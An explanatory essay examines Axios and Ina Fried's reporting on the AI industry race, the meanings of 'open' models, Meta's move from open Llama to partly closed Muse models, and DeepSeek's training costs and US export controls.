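# Ina Fried's reporting on AI industry competition and open versus closed models

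## Ina Fried's beat, the company race and the meanings of "open"

Ina Fried is an American technology journalist and the chief technology correspondent of the news website Axios. She covered chips for Bridge News and wrote for two newspapers in Orange County, California, before spending a decade at CNET, where her subjects included Microsoft and Apple. She moved to All Things Digital in late 2010 to cover mobile technology, to Re/code in 2014, and to Axios in 2017. She co-authors Axios AI+, its daily newsletter on artificial intelligence, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ina Turpen Fried*. Her author page, Axios' *Ina Fried*, shows that between 17 and 24 March 2026 she reported that Nvidia was restarting production of H200 chips for sale in China, that OpenAI was betting on a fusion startup backed by its own chief executive, Sam Altman, and that OpenAI would discontinue its Sora video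 app. She also wrote about an "arms race" in AI agents.

The words "race" and "open" are central to much of this coverage by Fried and her colleagues. Axios writers use both in more than one sense, so a reader who takes them at face value will misunderstand some of it.

### How an Axios story works

Axios calls its house style by a trademarked name, Smart Brevity. *Single-payer shock poll* (Allen, 2026), a newsletter by the company's co-founder, has a "Smart Brevity" count of 1,492 words at the top, and AI+ issues open with a similar count. A typical item begins with a sentence or two of news and continues in bullet points under bold labels. "Why it matters" introduces the stakes, "Yes, but" introduces a complication, and "The bottom line" introduces a closing verdict. "Our thought bubble" marks a reporter's own opinion.

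The labels do not reliably separate what a reporter has established from what an executive claims or what Axios thinks. Fried's Wikipedia story in *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), the AI+ issue of 2 October 2026, includes all three. The figure of an 8% fall in Wikipedia's page views came from Bernadette Meehan, who runs the Wikimedia Foundation and wants AI companies to pay for its data. Readers can check that OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from Wikimedia's public list of paying customers, and Fried added that Meehan has other agreements she would not disclose. The suggestion that AI "potentially" threatens the system that keeps Wikipedia running is Fried's judgement.

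Axios' December 2025 story *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* needs to be read with more care. It opens by reporting that OpenAI had declared an internal emergency over ChatGPT, Apple's top AI strategy executive was leaving, and Nvidia was insisting it wasn't worried about competition. The "Between the lines" section attributes all three to Google's surge. The evidence for this is decent for OpenAI, but for Apple it is only that the company was struggling with its own AI and considering Google's, which falls far short of explaining a resignation. The story closes with a private poll in which top AI executives all named Google as the American rival they feared most, but Axios didn't say who they were or how many took part.

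Bylines need the same attention. The October 2026 newsletter lists Fried and Madison Mills at the top, but Maria Curi wrote the lead story, on researchers who defy their own executives. Fried wrote the second item and Zachary Basu the third. The "code red" story cites Fried's reporting on Apple but also draws on Megan Morrone's work. It is safest to credit each item to whoever signed it, and to Axios where no signature settles who wrote it.

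### Ownership and the OpenAI deal

Cox Enterprises, a private conglomerate, bought about 70% of Axios in 2022 at a valuation of $525 million. The founders and employees kept the rest.

Axios also has a business partnership with OpenAI, one of the companies it covers most. Axios (2025) and OpenAI (2025) announced the three-year deal on 15 January 2025. OpenAI pays for new Axios local newsletters, at first in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. ChatGPT can answer questions with attributed summaries, quotations and links from Axios stories, and Axios can build its own products with OpenAI's technology. Neither announcement mentioned model training. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) later reported that Axios lets OpenAI train models on its free published coverage and that the arrangement has grown to thirteen newsletters. The amount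 OpenAI pays is confidential.

According to CJR, Axios does not mention its deal with OpenAI in most of its coverage of the company, except in stories about media deals. VandeHei, the chief executive, told the magazine that the contract is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. Some staff were uneasy about the lack of transparency, though CJR reported no case of OpenAI influencing a story, and Axios does print damaging material about its partner. The AI+ lead of 3 December 2025, in Axios (2025), covered lawsuits from families of ChatGPT users, the users' revolt over GPT-5 and doubts about how OpenAI would pay for $1.4 trillion of infrastructure. That coverage is some evidence of independence, but Axios should still tell readers of a story about who is beating OpenAI that OpenAI pays the publisher.

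### One race or three

The clearest account of "the race" in Axios's coverage is the AI+ lead of 27 November 2024. Axios (2024) described the competition as "less a single race than a triathlon". Companies compete to develop the most advanced foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT), to win customers by making AI useful, and to build the data centers and computing capacity that everything else depends on.

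The table below shows where Axios placed the main companies at the time. Axios listed Microsoft among the "other players" and did not grade it event by event, so the Microsoft row draws on remarks from different parts of the story.

| Company | Models, November 2024 | Customers | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In the lead, by a shrinking margin | Over 200 million weekly ChatGPT users, plus access to Microsoft's | Highly dependent on Microsoft's cloud |
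| Google | Level with OpenAI and Anthropic, less popular with developers | A global audience through search and Android | Know-how and money to expand as needed |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet a match for GPT-4, sometimes better | Far fewer users than ChatGPT; partnerships with firms wary of Microsoft | Amazon's cloud, some support from Alphabet |
| Meta | No direct challenge at the top; good small, cheap models | Over 3 billion social media users | No cloud business, much experience with data centers |
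| Microsoft | Reliant on OpenAI, with its own models in development | A huge installed base | Supplier of OpenAI's cloud |

The triathlon metaphor is flawed because a triathlon adds up times to produce one winner, and there is no agreed way to add a benchmark score to a customer count. Axios partly acknowledged this by writing that there is more than one way to win. The longer web version, *Who's winning the AI race*, also warned that critics regard the industry's benchmarks as unreliable or irrelevant, so even the contest over models has no trusted measure.

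Still, the division shows that the contests reward different assets, which a single ranking hides. A good research team with enough computing power can take the lead in models with one release. Winning customers depends more on habit, price, contracts and the products people already use, which is why Meta could reach billions of people in 2024 with models that did not rival the best. Data centers take money and time, and a company may own or rent them. A year after the triathlon story, Axios' *Why AI's winners won't be decided by benchmarks* (2025) treated balance sheets and business models as at least as important as performance charts. OpenAI had the leading consumer product but no other business to cover its costs. Meta's advertising business could make AI lucrative even if the company never built the best model.

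The contests do affect one another. In the *Fortune* opinion piece *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, the technology and finance writer Pejic (2026) claims that at the frontier cash often translates "linearly" into model quality. This is too strong. Google had more money than either startup and still went more than seven months in 2026 without a new proprietary model above its lighter Flash class. Meta also had plenty of money when Llama 4 disappointed.

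### The order in late 2026

The 2024 table is out of date. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) recounted how the lead had changed hands more than once by April 2026. OpenAI looked unstoppable until the fall of 2025, then Google's Gemini models outperformed OpenAI's, and by spring Anthropic had passed OpenAI in enterprise revenue on the strength of its coding tool. Corporate technology teams told Axios they were avoiding long commitments to any one model.

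OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the top three model developers at the end of November, but their order depends on the week and the test. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines several evaluations into one index. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) showed Google's new model tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 points on 30 September. Four weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index with a different mix of tests, on which the same models scored 57 (GPT-6 Astra) and 50 (Gemini 4 Argon). The next day Google took first place with another model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), although only selected users could try it. By 18 November Google had improved its score again and stood third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate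 its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

The model that ranks first overall isn't necessarily the best at everything. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields ranging from chip design to law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the firm ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Its overall rank is therefore irrelevant to a company buying a coding assistant.

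Which company leads in customers depends on the type of customer. Pejic puts third-quarter 2026 revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, and Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to language models at 55%. The 55% figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and it undercounts Google, which bundles much of its AI into its office and cloud products. ChatGPT still leads among consumers, though by less than before. Axios (2026) reported in March that Google was adding users faster than its rivals while Anthropic and OpenAI feuded over a Pentagon contract.

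Google has the most complete infrastructure position because it owns its chips, cloud and models. OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft. Axios (2026) reported in late April that the two had revised a partnership under which developers had to use Microsoft's Azure cloud to reach most OpenAI services, and the same week Amazon expanded access to OpenAI's models on its own platform. The blogger and former analyst Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts commitments to buy computing power at about $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. These totals measure promised spending rather than working data centers, and the OpenAI figure is surprisingly low given the $1.4 trillion that Axios reported a year earlier. Using such totals to rank companies requires knowing what each one counts.

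Microsoft still works heavily with other companies' models. Meta's position is harder to judge. Pejic finds that its Llama models lack influence, but Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described a recovery after heavy spending, when price was becoming a decisive advantage for many users.

Parekh and Pejic, writing eight days apart, both concluded that AI had become a race between Anthropic and one other company, but they named different rivals because they weighed different factors. Parekh compared model scores, revenue and valuations, and saw OpenAI as the rival. Pejic gave more weight to access to capital and ownership of the whole chain from chips to customers, and saw Google as the rival.

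### Degrees of openness

Companies in all these contests also decide how much of a model to release. The most important part is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6, keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service or a partner's. With an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models from August 2025, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it, usually without seeing the training data. An open-source model in the strict sense also comes with its code and enough information about its training data for someone else to rebuild the model. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research laboratory, met that standard in February 2024 when it published OLMo's weights, full training data and training code.

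The reason to insist on the data is that a model's weights reveal less than source code does. A programmer who has the source code of ordinary software can read how the program works and build it again. An outsider who has a model's weights can run and adjust the model, but cannot learn from them exactly which texts went into training, or repeat the training to check the developer's account of it.

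Axios' *"Open" software needs an AI rethink* explained this difficulty in February 2024. It contrasted OLMo with Meta's Llama 2, which Meta called open source even though it had released the weights but not the training data. Moez Draief, managing director of the AI company Mozilla.ai, told Axios that openness is a spectrum. The activist Cory Doctorow accused the industry of "openwashing", saying that companies call themselves open to escape regulation and criticism.

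The number of models that meet the strict definition of "open" has stayed small. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and had reason to count generously, which makes the result more convincing. There are exceptions outside the sixteen, including one Mozilla mentions, a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code.

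Whether a model counts as open or closed can also depend on timing, because some developers plan to start closed and open up later. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis named Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the leading open-weight model while noting that its weights were not yet out. Until they are released, nobody outside Moonshot and its partners can use it as an open-weight model.

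Axios has been inconsistent in how it labels DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose low-cost reasoning model alarmed investors in January 2025. That month Axios called DeepSeek's project "entirely open source", but in August 2025 it grouped DeepSeek with models that are only open-weight. The later label is correct, because DeepSeek let anyone download its weights and published papers on its methods but did not release the data needed to rebuild the model. Axios had already explained the distinction in February 2024, and in December 2025 it was again writing of Meta's "open source" Llama models, so its usage did not simply improve over time.

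So "open source" in an Axios story often means only "free to download". For some claims, this loose usage does little harm. A business that wants to run DeepSeek's model on its own servers, or avoid paying an American supplier per query, needs only the weights. But an outsider cannot use the weights alone to check a claim about how DeepSeek trained the model or what it cost.

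## Meta's move from open Llama models to a mix of open and closed

For years Meta was the largest American company to let outsiders download and modify its most advanced AI models. It now keeps its best models closed and releases the weights of others. Fried reported the outline of this policy on 6 April 2026, two days before Meta launched the first of the new models, and Meta's releases over the next six months mostly matched the report.

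### The Llama years

Meta released LLaMA, a large language model, in February 2023 for research use only, and received more than 100,000 requests for it, according to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023). The model soon leaked. On 6 June Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta suggesting that it had never meaningfully assessed how people might misuse LLaMA, and asking for proof that it was trying to reduce the risks. Ten days later Meta announced Voicebox, an audio-generating model, and kept it closed "because of the potential risks of misuse". Axios' *AI's next battle* (2023) reports both events but offers no evidence that the letter caused the decision.

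Meta was never open with everything. When it released Llama 2 free for commercial use in July 2023, Ryan Heath reported for Axios that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the company did not open its models automatically and had written that safety sometimes required closed ones. Clegg considered Llama 2 safe to release partly because it wasn't very capable. He did not consider it a frontier model, and he described the Llama models as "much, much dumber" than artificial general intelligence. That is a reasonable defense of releasing a weak model, but it becomes less convincing as the models grow more capable.

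Llama 3.1 405B, named for its 405 billion parameters, followed on 23 July 2024. Meta said that in its own evaluation the model was competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025, a forecast later cited in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*.

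The forecast was wrong. According to Fortune (2026), Llama 4 fell significantly behind its rivals in 2025, and in April of that year a Meta executive who has since left denied accusations that the company had trained on test questions. Meta then invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to rebuild Meta's AI work. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A spokesperson quoted in Inside Telecom's *Meta’s AI Ambitions Collide the Open-Source Dream* said Meta expected to train "a mix of open and closed models". It remained unclear which models would be open, when, and on what terms.

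### Zuckerberg's 2024 case for openness

Zuckerberg had published a long defense of openness alongside Llama 3.1, comparing AI to operating systems. Large companies once sold closed versions of Unix, but Linux, which anyone could use and change for free, later took over much of corporate computing. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop similarly, according to Axios' *Meta releases larger version of its open source AI model* (2024). The analogy applied to Meta only if several premises held.

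Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. Heise's *Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B* summarized Zuckerberg as saying that Meta had "other sources of income", and Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* that the company had no plans to sell AI subscriptions. Releasing free models therefore cost Meta, an advertising company, little in lost sales, but it could cost OpenAI a great deal because OpenAI's main product would now have a free competitor. Newton pointed out that Meta did not mention how it would benefit from this.

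One objection to open models is that somebody has to pay for them. CJR's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?* (2024) reported that Meta had spent close to $10 billion on AI research and development in a year. Its plan to keep spending helped cut its market value by more than $200 billion in a single day. CJR suggested that Meta could charge for support and extra features, as Red Hat does with Linux. Meta instead chose a business model closer to OpenAI's. In July 2026 it began charging developers for access to a closed model, at $1.25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $4.25 per million produced, according to Axios' *Meta updates its Spark model, releases developer version* (2026). Meta still makes most of its money from advertising, but selling access gives it a reason to keep its best models closed, and Zuckerberg's argument in his letter had depended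 on Meta having no such reason.

Zuckerberg also argued that developers gain control and save money. In a passage of his letter quoted by TipRanks, he promised better performance for the price than closed models, and called Llama 3.1 405B the best choice for fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and for distilling (using a large model to train a smaller one). Meta changed its license to let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models. Zuckerberg also resented Apple's rules, which limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want another company to have that power over AI.

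But Meta had kept some of that power over Llama. Its license required any company with more than 700 million users to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse. Six days before the letter, Fried reported in Axios' *Scoop: Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* (2024) that Meta would also withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images, audio and video as well as text, from customers in the European Union. European companies could not use them even though Meta was releasing them under an open license, and companies elsewhere might be unable to sell products in Europe that relied on them.

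Meta cited regulatory uncertainty. Fried explained that the dispute was about GDPR, the EU's existing data protection law, rather than its new AI Act, and whether Meta could train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Regulators had ordered Meta to pause that training in June. Meta still planned to launch in Britain, which has a nearly identical law, and said that EU regulators were taking much longer to interpret theirs. The planned text-only model would also be available in the EU.

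The restrictions mattered little to most developers outside Europe. A small company could download Llama 3.1, adapt it and keep using its copy whatever Meta decided later. The savings were less certain, because few developers could run a model that large on their own machines. Newton expected most to use a hosted version from one of Meta's 25 partners. Customers could still choose among several hosts, which they cannot do when one developer keeps the weights. This part of Zuckerberg's case holds up fairly well if "control" means control within Meta's limits.

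The safety premise is weaker. LWN's *Zuckerberg: Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) quoted the claim that open-source AI "will be safer than the alternatives". Zuckerberg reasoned that most of the harms people fear are unintentional, and that outsiders can find faults in a system they can examine. On deliberate misuse, he asked whether a model makes harm easier than a search engine already does. He added that when AI is widely available, large organizations can use it to restrain smaller bad actors.

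Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, rejected the comparison with software. In remarks to *Wired* quoted by CJR, he said that outsiders cannot scrutinize a model as they can an operating system, and that people fine-tune models for purposes that are sometimes "very bad". Newton argued that Meta cannot recall the weights once they are online, while a company that runs its own closed model can cut off a dangerous user or shut down the whole service. The search-engine comparison was a good argument in 2024, when models did little more than repackage public information, but it is not reassuring for a model that can carry out a plan.

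Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026 with Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words that argues against "an extreme concentration of power" in AI. He told Axios in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026) that he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss. This is a better argument than the claim that open models are simply safer, because Zuckerberg can admit that openness has risks and still hold that the alternative is worse. But Meta's own closed models are hard to reconcile with it.

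### Fried's scoop of April 2026

Before any of Wang's models had appeared, Fried reported in Axios' *Scoop: Meta to open source versions of its next AI models* how Meta planned to release them. Meta would eventually offer versions under an open-source license, but it would keep some pieces proprietary and some of the largest new models closed. Before opening anything, it wanted to make sure the models did not add new levels of safety risk.

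Fried named no source for any of this. The story introduces its opening claim with "Axios has learned" and attributes the details to unnamed "sources". It also relies on them for the report that Meta expected its models to trail the coming ones from OpenAI and Anthropic in some areas, and for Wang's view that those two companies were increasingly serving governments and businesses, which left Meta to concentrate on consumers. Anonymous sourcing is normal for a story about unreleased products, and the details were specific enough to be useful. But "eventually" and "versions" were vague enough that they would still have been accurate if Meta had opened one small model in 2028.

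In the story's "thought bubble", Axios said the strategy "increasingly looks like a hedge", with Meta open enough to win over developers and closed where its biggest models gave it an edge. The description is sound, but "hedge" is slightly misleading because a hedge protects against being wrong about the future, while Meta was using open and closed models for different jobs. "Hybrid", which also appears in the story, fits better.

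M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, was unimpressed. *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models* describes Meta's plan as the one Google and OpenAI already follow, which is to sell the best model as a closed product and release a smaller, less capable one for free. Developers who wanted an American open model already had several choices, so the U.S.-made option Wang talked about providing would add little. Llama had been different because Meta opened its main models from the start. Siegler thought that strategy had failed, and considered safety a partly legitimate but also convenient reason for holding models back.

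### The Muse releases

Meta's new models carry the name Muse. The main releases up to mid-October 2026 were as follows.

| Date | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed | Free to use, with possible rate limits |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Paid access for developers |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open | Apache 2.0, a standard permissive license |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | Paid access, with a discount on the coding product for developers who share their work |
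| 12 October | Muse Wonder, Muse Wonder Full | Closed | Developer access for Wonder; Full only for subscribers to Meta's coding product |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open | Meta's own license, with commercial limits |

Muse Spark's terms confirmed part of the scoop almost at once. Fried's launch story, Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026), reported that every version was free to use and that Meta still planned an open-source release. Although the model was free, Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described it as closed and as a break with Meta's earlier strategy. The same day, Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), so the promise of open versions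 no longer depended on anonymous sources.

The launch also supported what the sources had said about quality. A Meta executive told Fried that Muse Spark did not set a new state of the art, and the company acknowledged a gap in coding. These admissions deserve more trust than a company's favorable benchmarks, since Meta had nothing to gain by inventing them.

Meta took four months to release the first open weights, those of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a computer with a single consumer graphics chip (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). It launched the model on the day of Zuckerberg's essay (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). Siegler would have been entirely right if Meta had stopped there, but it also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 in the next few weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*,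 2026), and did so after a little over nine weeks.

That release, Muse Spark Open, is far larger, with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claims that two high-end Mac Studio desktop computers can run it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, supported the claim in Meta's title, calling it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that it scored 39 on Artificial Analysis's index. That put it ahead of several Western open models but behind the leading Chinese ones.

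Siegler's objection was half right. Meta released the models in the order Siegler predicted, but Muse Spark Open gave developers a much stronger American option than the ones they already had. Meta had moved on to Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Lambert thinks the open model is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training, which would make it older than the model Meta was selling.

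The claim that some pieces would stay proprietary is hard to check because Fried's sources did not specify which ones. Meta released the weights and software to run them faster, and its announcement does not mention training data. The model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, refers to using the model "without system guardrails" and advises developers to add their own. This suggests that Meta's own service has protections that the download lacks.

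Meta also kept more legal control over Spark Open than it had over Llama. According to Lambert, products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept Meta's acceptable use rules. A company deploying the model needs a separate license if its total revenue exceeds $20 million a month, a limit that affects far more companies than Llama's limit of 700 million users did. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so developers cannot be sure they may use them to train other models, which Meta expressly allowed with Llama 3.1. Meta permits internal research and applications, and Lambert expects many users to ignore the other conditions and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Even so, Meta's terms now get stricter as its models get better. Glimmer has a standard permissive license, Spark Open has a restrictive one, and Wonder's weights are not released at all.

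Meta says that it gave Muse Spark Open additional training against misuse and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's safety framework. This is consistent with the scoop's claim that a safety check would come first. But Meta designed the framework and judged the result, and it released the weights before its full evaluation report, so anyone who doubted the judgment could object only after the weights were public. The extra training also does little to address Hinton's worry about people retraining a model after downloading it.

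Muse Wonder is the test of the claim about Meta's largest models. Meta has not published the model's size, but Axios reported in July that the model, then code-named Watermelon, was using vastly more computing power than its predecessors. Meta launched it as a closed model. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta would not say whether it would open any of the Wonder family. "We're still committed to open source," said Wang, pointing to Muse Glimmer and to technology that lets people put Meta's Muse agent on hardware.

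Meta released Muse Spark Open three days later, which partly backed up that statement. The statement still did not commit Meta to anything about Wonder, and Meta could honor it indefinitely by opening only older models. As of 12 October, the scoop's claim that some of the largest models would stay closed was correct, though Meta could still change course.

How much Meta is withholding depends on how good Wonder is. Wang called the models "true frontier models", and Meta's own benchmarks showed them matching or beating the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried noted that the benchmarks were Meta's and told readers to watch for independent tests. Lambert's early assessment was close to Meta's. On traditional benchmarks, he put Wonder behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

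If that is right, Meta has a frontier model again and has chosen not to share its weights, two months after Zuckerberg warned against a future in which only some people and businesses have access to the most powerful AI. Meta can reply that its apps offer billions of people cheap access. In 2024, though, Zuckerberg promised that developers would be able to modify the best model, run it themselves and stop depending on the company that made it, which nobody outside Meta can do with Wonder.

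## DeepSeek and the contest between the United States and China

The strongest open-weight models now come from China. American investors and officials first took that prospect seriously in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a reasoning model called R1. In covering the contest between the two countries after that, Axios repeatedly returned to the arguments that export controls had sped up China's progress, that AI needed far less money than assumed, and that America had to release open models of its own.

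### Two days in January 2025

On 27 January, Axios' *Stunning breakthroughs from China's DeepSeek AI alarm U.S. rivals* reported that DeepSeek's app had reached No. 1 in Apple's App Store a week after R1's release. It put DeepSeek's training costs at about $6 million and said OpenAI was spending hundreds of millions. The next day's AI+ issue said that R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Axios also reported that Nvidia had lost $600 billion of market value in a day, while Apple had gained more than $100 billion. Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* gives Nvidia's loss as $589 billion (17%), the largest any company had suffered in one day.

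AI+ sensibly attributed the split to cheaper AI hurting the companies that sell it and helping the far more numerous companies that buy it. By the end of the week, Axios called the sell-off a "measured recalibration" of where the profits would go. The alarm lasted longer in Washington. The National Security Council was examining the security implications, and the White House press secretary said President Trump saw DeepSeek as a "wake-up call", according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025).

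None of these stories carries Fried's byline. The morning newsletter of 27 January, Axios (2025), credits the export-control argument to Scott Rosenberg and the market report to Ben Berkowitz. Dan Primack wrote Axios' *DeepSeek resets the board* (2025), which was more careful than the main story, saying DeepSeek had "allegedly" used less money, chips and energy. The AI+ items of 28 January are unsigned. The executives who spoke to Axios for that issue, Itamar Golan of Prompt Security and Levi Gundert of Recorded Future, discussed data security. Fried certainly wrote a DeepSeek story in June 2026, reporting that Microsoft was considering a DeepSeek model as a cheaper way to run its Copilot Cowork assistant (Axios, 2026).

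### What the $6 million paid for

Axios had handled the cost figure better ten days before the crash. In the AI+ issue of 17 January, it reported that training V3, the general model on which DeepSeek built R1, had cost roughly $5.6 million "according to the company". By 27 January, Axios had dropped the attribution and presented the sum as the training cost of DeepSeek's "entirely open source project".

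The number comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies the hours Nvidia H800 chips spent on each stage of training by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training V3 | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
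| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's pre-training took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. The $5.576 million figure is an estimate that assumes each chip rents for $2 an hour, not a sum that anyone actually paid. At $3 an hour, the estimate would be $8.4 million.

The report states that the total excludes earlier research and test runs, which can cost far more than the final run. Because the total is a rental rate multiplied by hours, it also leaves out salaries and the full price of buying the chips. It does not cover the training that turned V3 into R1, the model that frightened investors, or the cost of making the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason. Axios reported on 30 January that OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models. If DeepSeek did so, OpenAI had paid part of the cost of developing V3 or R1.

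The reported 2.8 million GPU hours for training V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to the model's size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million. This check assumes that DeepSeek described the model and data honestly.

DeepSeek was still unusually efficient. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million hours to train on the better H100 chip, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is eleven times as many hours as DeepSeek used, and would cost about $62 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental rate. The gap is impressive, but much smaller than the one Axios implied by comparing the rent for a single run with everything OpenAI was spending. American companies could also match DeepSeek's efficiency. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for the larger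 of the open models that OpenAI released that August.

### Did export controls speed China up?

Rosenberg wrote that withholding technology from China "might just be speeding up" its progress. This is true only if the controls made chips scarce for DeepSeek, the scarcity made its engineers more efficient, and the efficiency gain outweighed the lost computing power.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek was short of advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, its chief executive, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a weakened version of a chip that the United States had barred from China in 2022. The United States barred the H800 too in 2023.

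Rosenberg's story also gave the other side, reporting that DeepSeek "is said to have" built up a network of 10,000 Nvidia H100s by the time the controls arrived in 2022. But *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of, built the cluster in 2021, about two years before DeepSeek became a separate company. Axios therefore had the right number of chips but named a much more powerful one. The stockpile also explains less than the story suggests, because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, though the A100s may well have helped with earlier research.

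The same paper weakens the claim that scarcity produced the efficiency. In 2021, before there were any controls to work around, High-Flyer chose a server design that gave up about 17% of the performance of Nvidia's standard one but cost roughly half as much. Controls can still push companies to innovate. Stout (2026) reports in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that Ernest Liu and colleagues found that Chinese firms affected by a 2007 American export rule spent more on research and filed more patents. But a firm can file more patents and still be worse off than it would have been with the imports.

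Nobody has shown that the efficiency outweighed the lost chips, and Axios acknowledged that no one knows where DeepSeek would be without the controls. Events in 2026 suggest that Chinese companies are still short of computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, stopped taking new subscriptions days after launching Kimi K3 in July because demand exceeded its capacity. The White House also accused Moonshot of using export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. If that is right, Moonshot worked around the controls, which would be evidence against the claim that they were helping it.

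The AI+ issue of 17 January had made the more limited claim that the chip controls may have preserved a short American lead at the frontier while also speeding up Chinese work on efficiency. That claim holds up better. Stout goes further and calls the controls "expensive speed bumps" that push Chinese firms toward domestic suppliers. That is a serious drawback, but even this description implies that the controls slow Chinese firms down.

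### The money that AI was supposed to save

On 28 January AI+ suggested that "maybe" people could get what they wanted from AI without spending hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure. The newsletter added that everyone would still need Nvidia's chips and more data centers, though perhaps fewer than the industry had assumed the day before.

AI spending did not fall after the crash. Meta had planned $60 billion to $65 billion of capital investment for 2025, and Zuckerberg said that week that heavy spending would continue. By the following month, Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered, according to CSET's *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from a Georgetown University research center. In August 2025, Axios put AI spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, with no sign that the biggest companies wanted to pull back. A year later, Zachary Basu and Madison Mills reported in Axios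 (2026) that technology giants were still spending hundreds of billions, while a new DeepSeek coding model cost "pennies for vast amounts of code".

The argument failed as a forecast because it assumed that companies would train the same models for less money. A company that learns to train more cheaply can use the same budget to train a better model, and low prices attract more users, whose queries also need chips. Moonshot, for example, built a strong model on a small budget, then halted subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted it.

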